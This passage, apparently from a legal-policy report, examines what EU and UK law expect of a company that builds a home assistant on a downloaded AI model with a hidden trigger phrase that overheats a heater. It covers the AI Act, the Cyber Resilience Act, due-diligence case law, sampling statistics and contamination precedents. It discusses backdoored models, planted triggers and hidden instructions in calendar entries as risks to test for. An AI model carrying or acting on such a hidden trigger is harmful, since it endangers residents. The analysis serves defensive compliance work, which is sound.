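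Computing power is a poor measure of the danger that a modification adds. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model. Because the threshold is only a guide, the Commission could still decide that removing a powerful model's safeguards had significantly changed its systemic risk. However, an integrator planning a modest fine-tune can be fairly confident that it will not become the model's provider.

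*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines establish who must make sure that a smaller modification complies. The developer has documented the model it released, but the integrator may have no duty to document what it changed. If the fine-tuning introduced the dangerous response to the phrase, possibly nobody would have to record that in the model's file.

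The guidelines also apply only to the AI Act, so a court deciding who compensates the resident can still treat a company far below the threshold as the manufacturer of a modified product.

### What a developer has to tell an integrator

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents. The first covers how the provider trained and tested the model and its evaluation results. The provider must give it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second set is for integrators. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, it includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and information about the type and origin of the data.

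The regulator's file thus explicitly includes evaluation results, but the Commission's list for integrators, who need them most, does not. The integrator's documents must still explain the model's capabilities and limitations. A developer that knew its model ran heaters dangerously could not easily call that explanation complete if it left the behaviour out. As with the importer's papers, though, the documents cannot include information the developer never gathered.

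Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The representative is the regulators' local contact for questions about a model that has no importer.

Developers of open-weight models may be exempt from both sets of documents and from appointing a representative. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without payment, and publish its weights, architecture and information about use. The published information must cover at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

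The Commission interprets "open" fairly strictly. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies to obtain a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. Proportionate safety restrictions are acceptable. A licence that excludes the whole EU would presumably not qualify, since it denies people there the right to use the model. Developers may sell optional services alongside a free model, so they do not lose the exemption merely by offering a paid remote version.

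DeepSeek-R1, the model in which CrowdStrike found politically triggered coding flaws, probably qualifies for the exemption. DeepSeek released it under a permissive licence and trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. Applying the Commission's formula to the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level at which the exemption ends. If R1 qualifies, DeepSeek would not have to give a European integrator separate documentation or appoint an EU representative for the model. Because R1 came out before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet the remaining duties.

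The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers of models with systemic risk must supply all the documents, notify the Commission, test the models against deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. The Act does not require any other developers to search their general-purpose models for dangerous behaviours. The required search is for risks on the scale of the whole EU market, so a phrase that makes a model overheat one bedroom could easily fall outside it.

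It is unclear which Chinese developers, if any, have appointed representatives. Those that release only smaller open-weight models may not need one. An integrator considering a large or restrictively licensed model can ask the developer who its representative is, and should treat the lack of an answer as a warning.

### Agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25, an importer, distributor or deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The company then takes on all the provider's duties, including managing risks and making sure the system is accurate and robust. If a safety component is sold with a product under the product manufacturer's name, that manufacturer is the provider.

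The original provider is no longer considered the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. *Article 25* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's official online guide to the law, marks a 2026 amendment specifying that this help includes sharing technical documentation, giving access for testing, and informing the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a company to disclose dangerous behaviours to the next company in the chain.

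The duty falls on the original provider of a *system*, not on a developer that released only a model, which is unfortunate for most integrators. A system provider can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and it never has to disclose a failure it doesn't know about.

A separate paragraph, Article 25(4), covers suppliers of models. The provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The think tank CERRE explains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that this is meant to let providers that rely on other companies' components meet their own obligations.

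Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* reproduces the older wording of Article 25, which listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, added AI models by name and made breaches punishable by fines. MLex had reported provisional agreement on both changes in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model. An integrator that builds a high-risk system on a free general-purpose model therefore needs a written agreement with the developer about information and technical access, even if it simply downloaded the weights and the developer may never respond. A standard licence might count if it covered those subjects, but most licences barely cover them. The AI Office may publish voluntary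 template terms for these agreements.

If the developer refuses to sign the agreement, both companies could be in breach, but a national authority can act against the Dutch one far more easily. An integrator would be wise to leave such a model out of high-risk products. A signed agreement would at least give integrators some of the contractual protection that the Commission assumed, in 1976, that importers had.

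### The roles in the Dutch case

The table shows how these rules apply to the home assistant and its variants, assuming that the model is general-purpose and, except where stated, that its developer has not excluded the EU.

| What the Dutch company does | Provider of the model | Provider of the assistant | Importer or distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads an open-weight model and sells the assistant under its own brand | Foreign developer | Dutch company | None |
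| Uses the model as a remote service | Foreign developer | Dutch company | None |
| Fine-tunes the downloaded model on household recordings | Foreign developer, though possibly nobody has to document the changes | Dutch company | None |
| Downloads a model whose licence clearly excludes the EU | Dutch company, on the Commission's reading | Dutch company | None |
| Buys finished devices outside the EU and keeps the maker's brand | Foreign developer | Foreign manufacturer | Dutch company is the importer |
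| Buys the same devices from the German wholesaler that brought them into the EU | Foreign developer | Foreign manufacturer | Wholesaler is the importer, Dutch company is a distributor |
| Puts its own brand on the wholesaler's devices | Foreign developer | Dutch company, if the device is high-risk | Wholesaler is the importer |

Even where the table lists an importer, that company may have no duties under Article 23, because the assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III does not list home heating. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used solely for convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The resident's burns suggest that the assistant falls within this exception. But it would be high-risk as a safety component only if the product also needed an outside body's approval, and manufacturers assess most household electronics themselves.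 Approval needed only because of radio interference does not count.

The answer could change if the assistant controlled a gas boiler. EU law requires outside approval for gas appliances, so an assistant sold as a safety component of one could well be high-risk. The importer would then have to make all the checks in Article 23, even though the model and the phrase were the same. The importer would not have to make these checks for the electric heater, although ordinary product safety law would still apply.

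### Dates and enforcement

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 23 to 25 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I.

Some imported systems will remain exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully placed even one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. An importer could therefore bring in the gas-boiler assistant in July 2028 and sell it for years without the Article 23 checks. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside the assistant counts as a significant design change. If it does not, an update could introduce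 a new hidden behaviour into a product that the importer never had to check.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

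The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the office now expects providers to have prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for such providers, so it has first-hand knowledge of the requests but also a reason to stress the need for a representative. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could restrict or even recall models. The enforcement reported so far has consisted mainly of questions and warnings.

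A new complaints channel may matter more to integrators. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that an integrator can report a model's provider to the AI Office if it has not received the documents it is owed. The Act gives this right to "downstream providers", and the definition reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur refers to models supplied by another entity "based on contractual relations". A developer might argue that an anonymous download creates no such relation. The integrator's best reply is to point to the licence, so it should keep a copy of the version it accepted.

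National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will supervise most importers and distributors. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

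## How much checking is enough before sale

The AI Act requires importers to check documents, and it does not cover most household products. English courts have ruled many times on how closely a seller must examine the goods themselves, mostly in prosecutions over toys, crayons and pencils. These rulings do not bind a Dutch court and none concerns AI, but the courts specified what each seller had done and why it was not enough.

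### A supplier's word and a small sample

In these prosecutions, a seller commits an offence by supplying goods that break the rules, even unknowingly, but it has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Nottingham City Council's *Ensuring compliance with Trading Standards law* (2011), a guide from the local enforcement office, says the seller needs a system for complying with the law and a way to make sure people follow it. In a civil negligence claim, the injured person has to prove that the seller was at fault, so a seller could fail to prove this defence and still win the civil case.

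A written promise from the supplier is not enough. In *Taylor v Lawrence Fraser* (1977), a wholesaler sold toys whose paint contained too much lead. The manufacturers had promised in writing that the toys complied, and the wholesaler had told local trading standards officers that they could take samples at any time. The court rejected the wholesaler's defence because it could have had the paint analysed and could not leave that job to a public authority. An integrator would be in much the same position if it skipped testing because government evaluators were free to test the model.

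In *Garrett v Boots* (1980), Boots, a large chain of chemists, had told its suppliers about the rules on heavy metals in pencils and made compliance a condition of the contract. The court held that Boots should also have tested pencils at random, though it might not have expected this of a village shop. Boots lost because it had done no random testing, even though the court accepted that such tests might not have found the bad pencils.

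That reasoning would be harsh on an integrator whose model has a hidden trigger, because the integrator could not excuse a missing test by showing that the test would probably have found nothing. The same argument can succeed in a civil claim, where the injured person normally has to show that the missing check would have prevented the injury.

The importers in two later cases did test their goods, but only a few of them. Raysun imported crayons from Hong Kong once a year, in a single batch of 84,000 to 120,000 packets. It told the manufacturer the British requirements, asked to hear only about bad test results, and had one packet analysed in the UK. The packet passed and no bad results arrived. In *Rotherham v Raysun* (1988) the court held that one packet was too small a sample, and that hearing nothing did not show that anyone had run a test. A buyer of an AI model should be equally careful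 not to treat a missing safety result as a good one.

P & M Supplies imported toys from China, and the toys' eyes came off. One of the company's directors had visited the factory to check its methods. The company inspected 114 toys from a batch of 80,000 and tested 18. The court in *P & M Supplies v Devon* (1991) found this inadequate and said the company had to prove that its sample was statistically large enough.

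The quantities in these cases come from Nottingham's short summaries. Oxfordshire County Council's *Examples of previous court cases* gives the same figures in almost the same words, so it is not independent confirmation. But a law report in *The Independent* describes a similar result in *Dudley v Robert Firman* (1992), where a cushion maker's random sampling for fire safety had produced only three laboratory certificates. The court held that this was not enough to count as reasonable precautions.

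### Where the courts stop

Parliament put part of this approach into the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Under section 39, a seller can rely on information from someone else only if doing so was reasonable in all the circumstances. The court must consider what the seller did to verify the information, what else it could reasonably have done, and whether the seller had any reason to disbelieve the information.

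Magistrates applied the section to the sole British agent of a German toy company in a case that reached the High Court as *Kenworthy v The Council for the Borough of North Tyneside* (2007). The agent had supplied a painted hammer bench, made in Bulgaria, that contained too much lead and chromium. His contract guaranteed that the toys met safety rules. He could have had the technical files for free, but he asked for them only when a customer or the authorities wanted them. Nobody had tested the batch of 900. The magistrates convicted him because he could have asked for test results, or at least asked how often the company tested.

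The High Court quashed the conviction because the magistrates had never considered whether the paint would endanger a child. The court did not decide whether the agent had been diligent, so the magistrates' reasoning carries little authority. Their reasoning is still a sensible reading of section 39, and an integrator that has never asked the developer a question would struggle to rebut it.

Courts accept limits on how much checking a seller must do. In *Bibby-Cheshire v Golden Wonder* (1972), a crisp maker that had sold underweight bags succeeded in its defence. It used the best machines available and could not afford to weigh each of 20 million bags a week, but it ran efficient random checks to make sure that no machine consistently underfilled. In *London Borough of Croydon v Pinch A Pound (UK) Ltd* (2010), about a shop that sold a knife to two 15-year-olds, the High Court confirmed that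 a seller must take all reasonable precautions, but not every possible one. It quoted Lord Diplock in the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), who said that which precautions are reasonable depends on the nature of the business and "the gravity of the injury which it is sought to prevent".

Two civil cases are closer to the integrator's position because each involves a manufacturer that used another company's part in its product. In *Winward v TVR* (1986), the sports car maker TVR fitted a Ford engine whose carburettor had a design defect. TVR was liable in negligence because it relied on the supplier's reputation and did not look for shortcomings.

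The result was different in a 2004 case about floodlights, which Maitland Chambers' *Trac Time Control Ltd v Moss Plastic Parts Ltd* summarises. A supplier had made plastic housings from a material that did not meet the floodlight maker's specification. The court held that the floodlight maker was not negligent in missing the defects, because they were not obvious and it had no reason to suspect them.

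The Dutch company would rely on the floodlight case, since nothing about its model suggested a dangerous phrase. But the floodlight maker had an agreed specification that its supplier breached, while a company that downloads a model usually has none. The floodlight maker also had no warning, whereas an integrator can hardly say, after the published tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models, that it had no reason to suspect hidden behaviours in AI models generally, although it can still say that it had no reason to suspect the particular model it used.

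### What food importers have to do

American law gives food importers a much more detailed procedure, the Foreign Supplier Verification Program, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up in a 2015 rule. The importer, usually the food's American owner or buyer when it enters the country, must have its own programme for each food and each supplier.

The importer first has a qualified person identify the food's known or reasonably foreseeable hazards, including substances that someone might add deliberately for financial gain. That person then assesses how likely each hazard is without controls and how badly it could hurt people.

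Next, the importer evaluates the supplier by considering who controls each hazard and the supplier's procedures, FDA record and past test results. If it approves the supplier, it verifies that the controls work by auditing the site, sampling and testing the food, reviewing the supplier's safety records or using another suitable method. When the supplier controls a hazard that could cause serious illness or death, the importer must normally have the site audited before the first import and every year afterwards. It can use another method instead only if it explains in writing why that method gives adequate assurance.

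The importer must act if the supplier falls short, and may have to stop buying from it. It must reconsider its evaluation at least every three years, or sooner if it learns of a new concern, and generally keep records for two years. It may use an outside expert's analysis if it reviews the work. The supplier may test its own food but may not otherwise verify itself. Very small importers can rely largely on written assurances from their suppliers, although a written assurance did not protect the wholesaler in *Taylor*.

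Under this procedure, the company selling the home assistant would first list the ways it could harm people, such as overheating a room or unlocking a door, before considering the developer's nationality. A careful analyst would foresee that the model might run a heater when it should not, even though nobody could foresee the particular phrase. The company would then struggle to verify the model, because a burn can be serious and a developer with no contract is unlikely to admit an auditor. It would have to explain in writing why its own tests were an adequate substitute, or choose another model.

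### Checking where software comes from

The US Department of Commerce's connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 requires importers and manufacturers of passenger vehicles to establish who made certain parts rather than how well they work. From model year 2027, the rule bans the import and sale of vehicles whose software for outside connections or automated driving comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. A similar ban on connection hardware starts with model year 2030.

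A company that imports or makes vehicles with foreign software of this kind must first trace the software's origin. At least 60 days before the first import or sale, it must file a declaration of conformity with the department, certifying that it has not knowingly broken the ban and that it has done due diligence, either itself or through an outside assessor. It must keep the supporting records for ten years. The department dropped an earlier plan to make every company submit a full list of software components.

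"Knowingly" covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and the department can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. An importer that never asks which model its supplier built on is therefore taking a risk. Asking for the product's name would not be enough. Anysphere, for example, sold Composer 2 without telling customers about its Chinese base model.

Open-weight models may not qualify for the rule's open-source exemption. The exemption covers software if people can obtain, change and share all of its human-readable source code, but weights are numbers, and developers often withhold the training code and data. The exemption also ends when a company modifies the software for proprietary purposes and does not share the result, as many companies do when they fine-tune a model. A model that steers the car could therefore fall under the ban even if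 anyone can download it. A voice assistant that only answers questions about the radio probably would not, because it does not run the car's connections or its driving.

Tracing a model's origin is easier than searching it for hidden behaviours, because where it came from is a question with a definite answer. But the importer learns little about safety from that answer. The Dutch company could truthfully declare its model's origin and still know nothing about the heater.

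### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of connected products, will matter most to the Dutch company. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, so it applies even to an ordinary home assistant that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk. According to the law firm CMS, a business that builds an AI model into a product and sells it under its own name is the product's manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the model is one of the product's components.

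The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt from them unless someone substantially modifies the product later, but separate reporting duties began in September 2026. CMS regards fine-tuning as a strong sign of substantial modification, so a company that retrains the model in an older product could lose the exemption.

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components so that they do not compromise the product's security. This duty expressly covers free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A developer that gives its model away may owe the integrator very little, but the integrator still has to check the model. If the integrator finds a vulnerability in the model, it must fix the problem in its own product and tell whoever maintains the model.

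The Act's introductory text gives four examples of due diligence. A manufacturer can check whether the component carries the CE mark, whether it regularly receives security updates, and whether public databases list any vulnerabilities in it. It can also run additional security tests. The right amount of checking depends on the risk. For a downloaded model, the first three checks are likely to reveal little about hidden behaviours, so the company has to rely on its own tests. A bare set of weights may have no CE mark, developers tend to replace models rather than repair them, and vulnerability databases were designed for flaws in code.

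Some checks are much easier, such as checking a model's file format. CMS reports that security researchers found about 100 models on a large repository that automatically ran malicious code when loaded. The attacker had put an ordinary program in the file, so the danger did not come from what the model learned in training. The repository's scanners can miss such files, but an integrator can avoid most of the risk by accepting only file formats that store numbers and cannot run code.

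Article 13(5) may treat downloading a model differently from renting it as a remote service, although CMS sees little legal difference between the two. The Act treats remote processing as part of the product if the manufacturer developed it or had it developed under its responsibility, and it is not obvious that another company's general-purpose model meets that condition. The manufacturer must still assess the risk of relying on the service.

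If the Dutch company instead imports a finished assistant under a foreign brand, Article 19 applies. The company must make checks much like those in Article 23 of the AI Act and, similarly, must not sell a product it has reason to doubt. It must also make sure that the product comes with an end date for security support. Under Article 20, a distributor must act with due care and check the CE mark and the main accompanying information. Under Article 21, an importer or distributor that sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it becomes the manufacturer and must examine the components.

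The Cyber Resilience Act may require a stricter conformity assessment than the AI Act, though. It lists "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" among its important products, whose manufacturers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply recognised standards or certification schemes.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the heater phrase. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The phrase fits this definition well, especially if someone planted it, because an outsider who learned it could play it to the assistant through a television or a phone. The company could reply that an accidental link nobody knew about is a safety fault, not a security one. In any case, the Act bans the sale of products with *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, so this ban would not cover a phrase that nobody had discovered. The general duty to provide security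 appropriate to the risks would still apply.

### How many tests find a fault

The court in *P & M Supplies* asked for a statistically adequate sample, and the mathematics for that is short. Suppose a fault appears in a proportion *p* of cases. One random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

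1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the tester needs about 3/*p* tests.

| How often the fault appears | Tests needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
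| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

The formula also gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible when every tested item passes. If all 18 of P & M's tested toys had passed, up to 15 percent of the batch, or about 12,000 toys, could still have been faulty at the same level of confidence. If all 114 inspected toys had passed, the limit would have been about 2.6 percent, or 2,100 toys. Testing Raysun's single packet could rule out almost nothing, because it would have had a 5 percent chance of passing even if 95 percent of the crayons were bad.

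Batch size hardly affects these results. A sample of 299 toys gives the same assurance about a 1 percent fault rate whether the importer bought 80,000 or 8 million. Courts are still right to demand more from large importers, because the same fault rate hurts more people in a bigger batch. But sampling is a poor way to find a single dangerous toy. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one among 80,000, P & M would have had to test 76,000. An importer that can't tolerate even one has to control how the factory makes the toys.

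An AI model is far cheaper to test than a toy. Testing does not destroy the model, and a company can connect it to a simulated house. A program can then record every command to the heater and flag any full-power command that nobody requested, so people need not read every answer. Three million requests of 300 tokens each would use 900 million tokens, which would cost $450 at an assumed 50 cents per million. A company that ran only a few dozen requests before launch could not plead, as Golden Wonder did, that more checking was economically impossible.

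Users will quickly give the assistant more commands than a small test did. If 5,000 homes each give it 20 commands a day, it receives 100,000 commands a day, and a fault that appears once in a million commands will appear about every ten days. A company that ran 3,000 tests before launch would have had only a 0.3 percent chance of seeing it.

These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble what residents will say. Three million small variations on 50 commands give much less assurance than the formula indicates. The company would need requests from people of different ages and dialects, including half-finished sentences and speech the microphone picked up incorrectly.

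### Testing a suspicion

A company that already suspects a particular behaviour faces an easier problem. It can put the suspected cause into half of its tests, leave it out of the other half and compare the results. Take the gap that Hirundo reported between hackable apps for an American contractor and a Chinese one, 70 percent against 59 percent. With the usual 5 percent threshold for significance and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size, each group needs about

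(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.59 × 0.41) / (0.70 − 0.59)² ≈ 293 apps.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. A team that repeated the comparison with Hirundo's 190 apps per contractor would miss a real gap this large about four times in ten. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many apps.

Checking many suspicions increases the chance of a false alarm. At the 5 percent threshold, a company that tests 20 harmless phrases will see about one on average. It can guard against this by dividing the threshold by 20, which raises the requirement from 293 apps per group to about 560. That is still manageable, so a court could reasonably ask why a company had not tested the suspicions researchers had already published about its model.

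### A phrase that nobody thinks to say

Random testing works when ordinary inputs sometimes trigger the fault. But the trigger can be a phrase that never occurs in the test set. In that case *p* is zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of detection however many tests the company runs.

Trying phrases systematically is practical only for very short triggers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a tester can try every single word in 10,000 requests and every pair in 100 million. There are 10²⁰ sequences of five words, which would take about 3 million years to try at a million tests a second. The trigger could also depend on the date, the temperature or something earlier in the conversation, which a list of phrases would not cover.

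The rate in testing may also be a poor guide to the rate in use. The resident did say the phrase, so it was possible in ordinary speech, however unlikely. Testing can show that such accidents are rare, but anyone who knows a planted trigger can use it deliberately whenever they like.

Testing crayons for lead avoids this problem because the lead is there whoever runs the test, and a laboratory can look for it without knowing which child will chew the crayon. The nearest equivalent for a model would be a test of its weights, but the scanners that attempt this are new and limited.

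However, a company can make the phrase less dangerous without finding it by adding a limit that cuts the heater's power after a set time or above a set temperature. The limit can be in simple software between the model and the heater, or in the heater itself. It works the same way for every phrase, so the company can test it thoroughly with a few commands.

### What a court could expect of the Dutch company

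A court would probably expect the company to know exactly which model it had obtained. The company should record the model's name, version, source and licence, confirm that the file matches the one the developer published, and refuse files that can run code. If the model is a modified version of another, the company should also ask which model it was based on.

The importer should read the published evaluations and security research on the model, then ask the developer specific questions, such as whether anyone has tested it for controlling household devices. In *Riley v Webb* (1987), a wholesaler had dealt with its supplier for 15 years, and its order forms required goods to meet "any relevant statutory requirements". According to Nottingham's summary, the wholesaler still lost because it could have asked for an assurance about the particular goods. The developer may not reply, but the importer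 would then know that it had to depend on its own checks.

An outside test is useful if it checks for the right fault. Business Companion, a guidance website for British traders, accepts reports from any outside tester but says that one from an accredited laboratory deserves far more confidence. But even a competent tester may not have looked for the relevant fault. In *Sutton v Perry Sanger* (1971), a dealer who had sold a crossbreed dog as a Sheltie argued that a vet had seen it and raised no objection. Nobody had asked the vet about the dog's breed, and the dealer lost. Similarly, a report on a model's hacking skills is weak evidence that the model can safely control a heater.

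The company's own tests should focus on the functions that can hurt people. It should run many thousands of varied requests in Dutch and the other languages its customers speak, and check every heating and lock command automatically. It should also ask for dangerous things directly, hide instructions in calendar entries, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. A small company could afford this, although a court might expect more from a large one. The company should also keep records, since it may have to prove years later what it did.

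Above all, a court could expect the limit on the heater, because it is cheap, the possible injury is serious, and the company did not have to foresee the phrase to know that a language model sometimes makes mistakes. A claim of carelessness would also be strongest here, since the resident could show that a cut-off after an hour would have stopped the heater long before morning, while it would be hard to show that more testing would have found the phrase.

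A court could not reasonably expect the Dutch company to guess the phrase, prove that the model had no other triggers, or audit training data that the developer never released. It probably could not yet expect a scan for planted triggers either. That could change if such tools become reliable and easy to use, since the company's 8-billion-parameter model is within the size range on which Microsoft tested its scanner.

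## Contaminated imports that passed the standard tests

Importers of physical goods faced hidden dangers long before anyone sold AI models. In the heparin, melamine and Volkswagen cases, someone had altered the product so that it would pass the standard test. In Panama and The Gambia, a poison reached patients because nobody ran the right test. Several of the companies that ended up in court said they had bought the product in good faith.

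### Heparin

Heparin is a blood thinner that hospitals give to dialysis and heart surgery patients. Much of it comes from Chinese pig intestines, which small village workshops process into crude heparin. Traders combine batches from many workshops and sell them to factories for refining, according to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL) of Wisconsin partly owned one such factory, Changzhou SPL, and supplied Baxter, which sold about half of all heparin in the United States.

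Some of this heparin contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a chemically modified version of a cheap substance that people take for arthritis. The standard test measured how strongly a sample slowed clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that the test relied on impure samples being too weak to pass. But OSCS also slows clotting, so the mixture passed.

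In patients, OSCS could trigger the release of bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and sharply lowers blood pressure. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* cites experiments in which OSCS had this effect in rats and pigs, and a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented it.

The FDA first heard of severe reactions in dialysis patients on 4 January 2008, and investigators at first suspected a medical device. Within days, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspected Baxter's heparin. Its researchers later compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and found the reactions were associated with Baxter's product. Baxter began a recall on 17 January, but the FDA and outside scientists did not identify OSCS and publish a test for it until March. SPL then tested its earlier supplies and found OSCS in some dating back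 to 2006, more than a year before anyone noticed the reactions.

The FDA cited 81 deaths, according to Scientific American, while *Heparin Mimetics* reports 246 recorded deaths among patients who received heparin during the crisis. The contaminant may not have caused all the deaths in either figure. GAO found that the FDA had examined 94 death reports and considered heparin the probable cause of three, but could not tell whether those three patients had received contaminated heparin because their reports did not give lot numbers. Only 13 of the 94 reports gave lot numbers, and many of the patients had already been very ill.

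The evidence that OSCS caused the reactions in general is much stronger. It includes the CDC's comparison, the animal experiments, and reports to the FDA of 176 adverse events in February 2008, compared with 13 a year earlier and 7 a year later. Publicity probably encouraged some of those reports, but it is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Nobody has established who added the OSCS. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* concludes from chemical analysis that someone added such contaminants deliberately at an early stage of production. Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012) also places the source earlier in the supply chain than Changzhou SPL. FDA inspectors could not trace it much further, partly because two Chinese traders refused them full access.

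The companies and the regulator had missed chances to look more closely. Nelson (2008) told a House hearing that the FDA had not inspected the Changzhou plant before approving it as Baxter's source in 2004. After the crisis, the FDA criticised the plant's system for evaluating its suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contaminated heparin called a global issue*.

With the culprit unknown, patients and their families sued the American companies. Federal cases went to one judge in Ohio for pre-trial work, and other cases went ahead in state courts. In 2011 a jury in Chicago ordered Baxter and SPL to pay $625,000 over the death of one man. Claimants had to connect their injuries to contaminated heparin, which missing lot numbers made harder, but they did not have to identify who added the OSCS.

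The old test for heparin measured only what a sample did to blood. In October 2009 the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets American drug standards, added two tests that identify what the sample contains. One uses a magnetic field to reveal its molecular structure, and the other separates its ingredients.

### Melamine in pet food

ChemNutra, a small company in Las Vegas, imported more than 800 tonnes of wheat gluten from China between November 2006 and February 2007. Pet food manufacturers used it to thicken gravy. The gluten was labelled as at least 75 percent protein but contained less, and a supplier had added melamine, a chemical used to make plastics and fertilisers.

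Laboratories commonly estimate protein by measuring a food's nitrogen and multiplying it by a fixed factor, which is 5.7 for wheat. Melamine is about two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so each gram registers as 0.667 × 5.7, or about 3.8 grams of protein. Suppose a powder is really 60 percent protein and melamine makes up a fraction *m* of the mixture. The test will then show

60(1 − *m*) + 380*m* percent protein.

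This reaches 75 percent when *m* is about 0.047, so less than 5 percent melamine is enough.

Pet owners and vets noticed the harm first, when cats and dogs developed kidney failure. After receiving complaints, Menu Foods, a Canadian manufacturer, began a large recall in March 2007. Two weeks later, the FDA announced that it had found melamine. Melamine is not very poisonous alone, but it forms crystals in the kidneys when it combines with cyanuric acid, a related chemical that was also in the food. Owners reported the deaths of about 1,950 cats and 2,200 dogs, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri's *Business Owners Plead Guilty to Distributing Tainted Ingredient Used in Pet Food* (2009). These figures are rough because the United States has no national system for tracking pet deaths.

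In 2008 a federal grand jury indicted ChemNutra, its owners Sally Qing Miller and Stephen Miller, and two Chinese businesses and their executives, as the Los Angeles Times' *Charges filed in pet food case* reported. The Americans faced 26 food-law counts and one felony count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to *Couple Pleads Guilty In Toxic Chinese Pet Food Case*. The Millers and ChemNutra each pleaded guilty to only two misdemeanours, selling adulterated food and selling misbranded food.

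The Millers could have gone to prison for up to two years. Instead, a judge gave each of them three years of probation and a $5,000 fine, and fined the company $25,000, according to AVMA's *Judge sentences importers of melamine-contaminated ingredients* (2010). The judge ordered no further compensation because companies that had supplied, made or sold the food had already agreed to a $24 million civil settlement.

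ChemNutra maintained that it was a victim of fraud. In a company statement, *Sentencing for ChemNutra Over Misdemeanor Violations in Melamine Litigation* (GlobeNewswire, 2010), Miller said prosecutors believed the company should have known that its suppliers had avoided Chinese government inspection, which he said "was impossible to know".

The guilty pleas left that dispute unresolved because the misdemeanours required no proof of knowledge or intent. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, selling adulterated food across state lines is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if the seller intended to defraud or mislead, or has a previous conviction under the Act.

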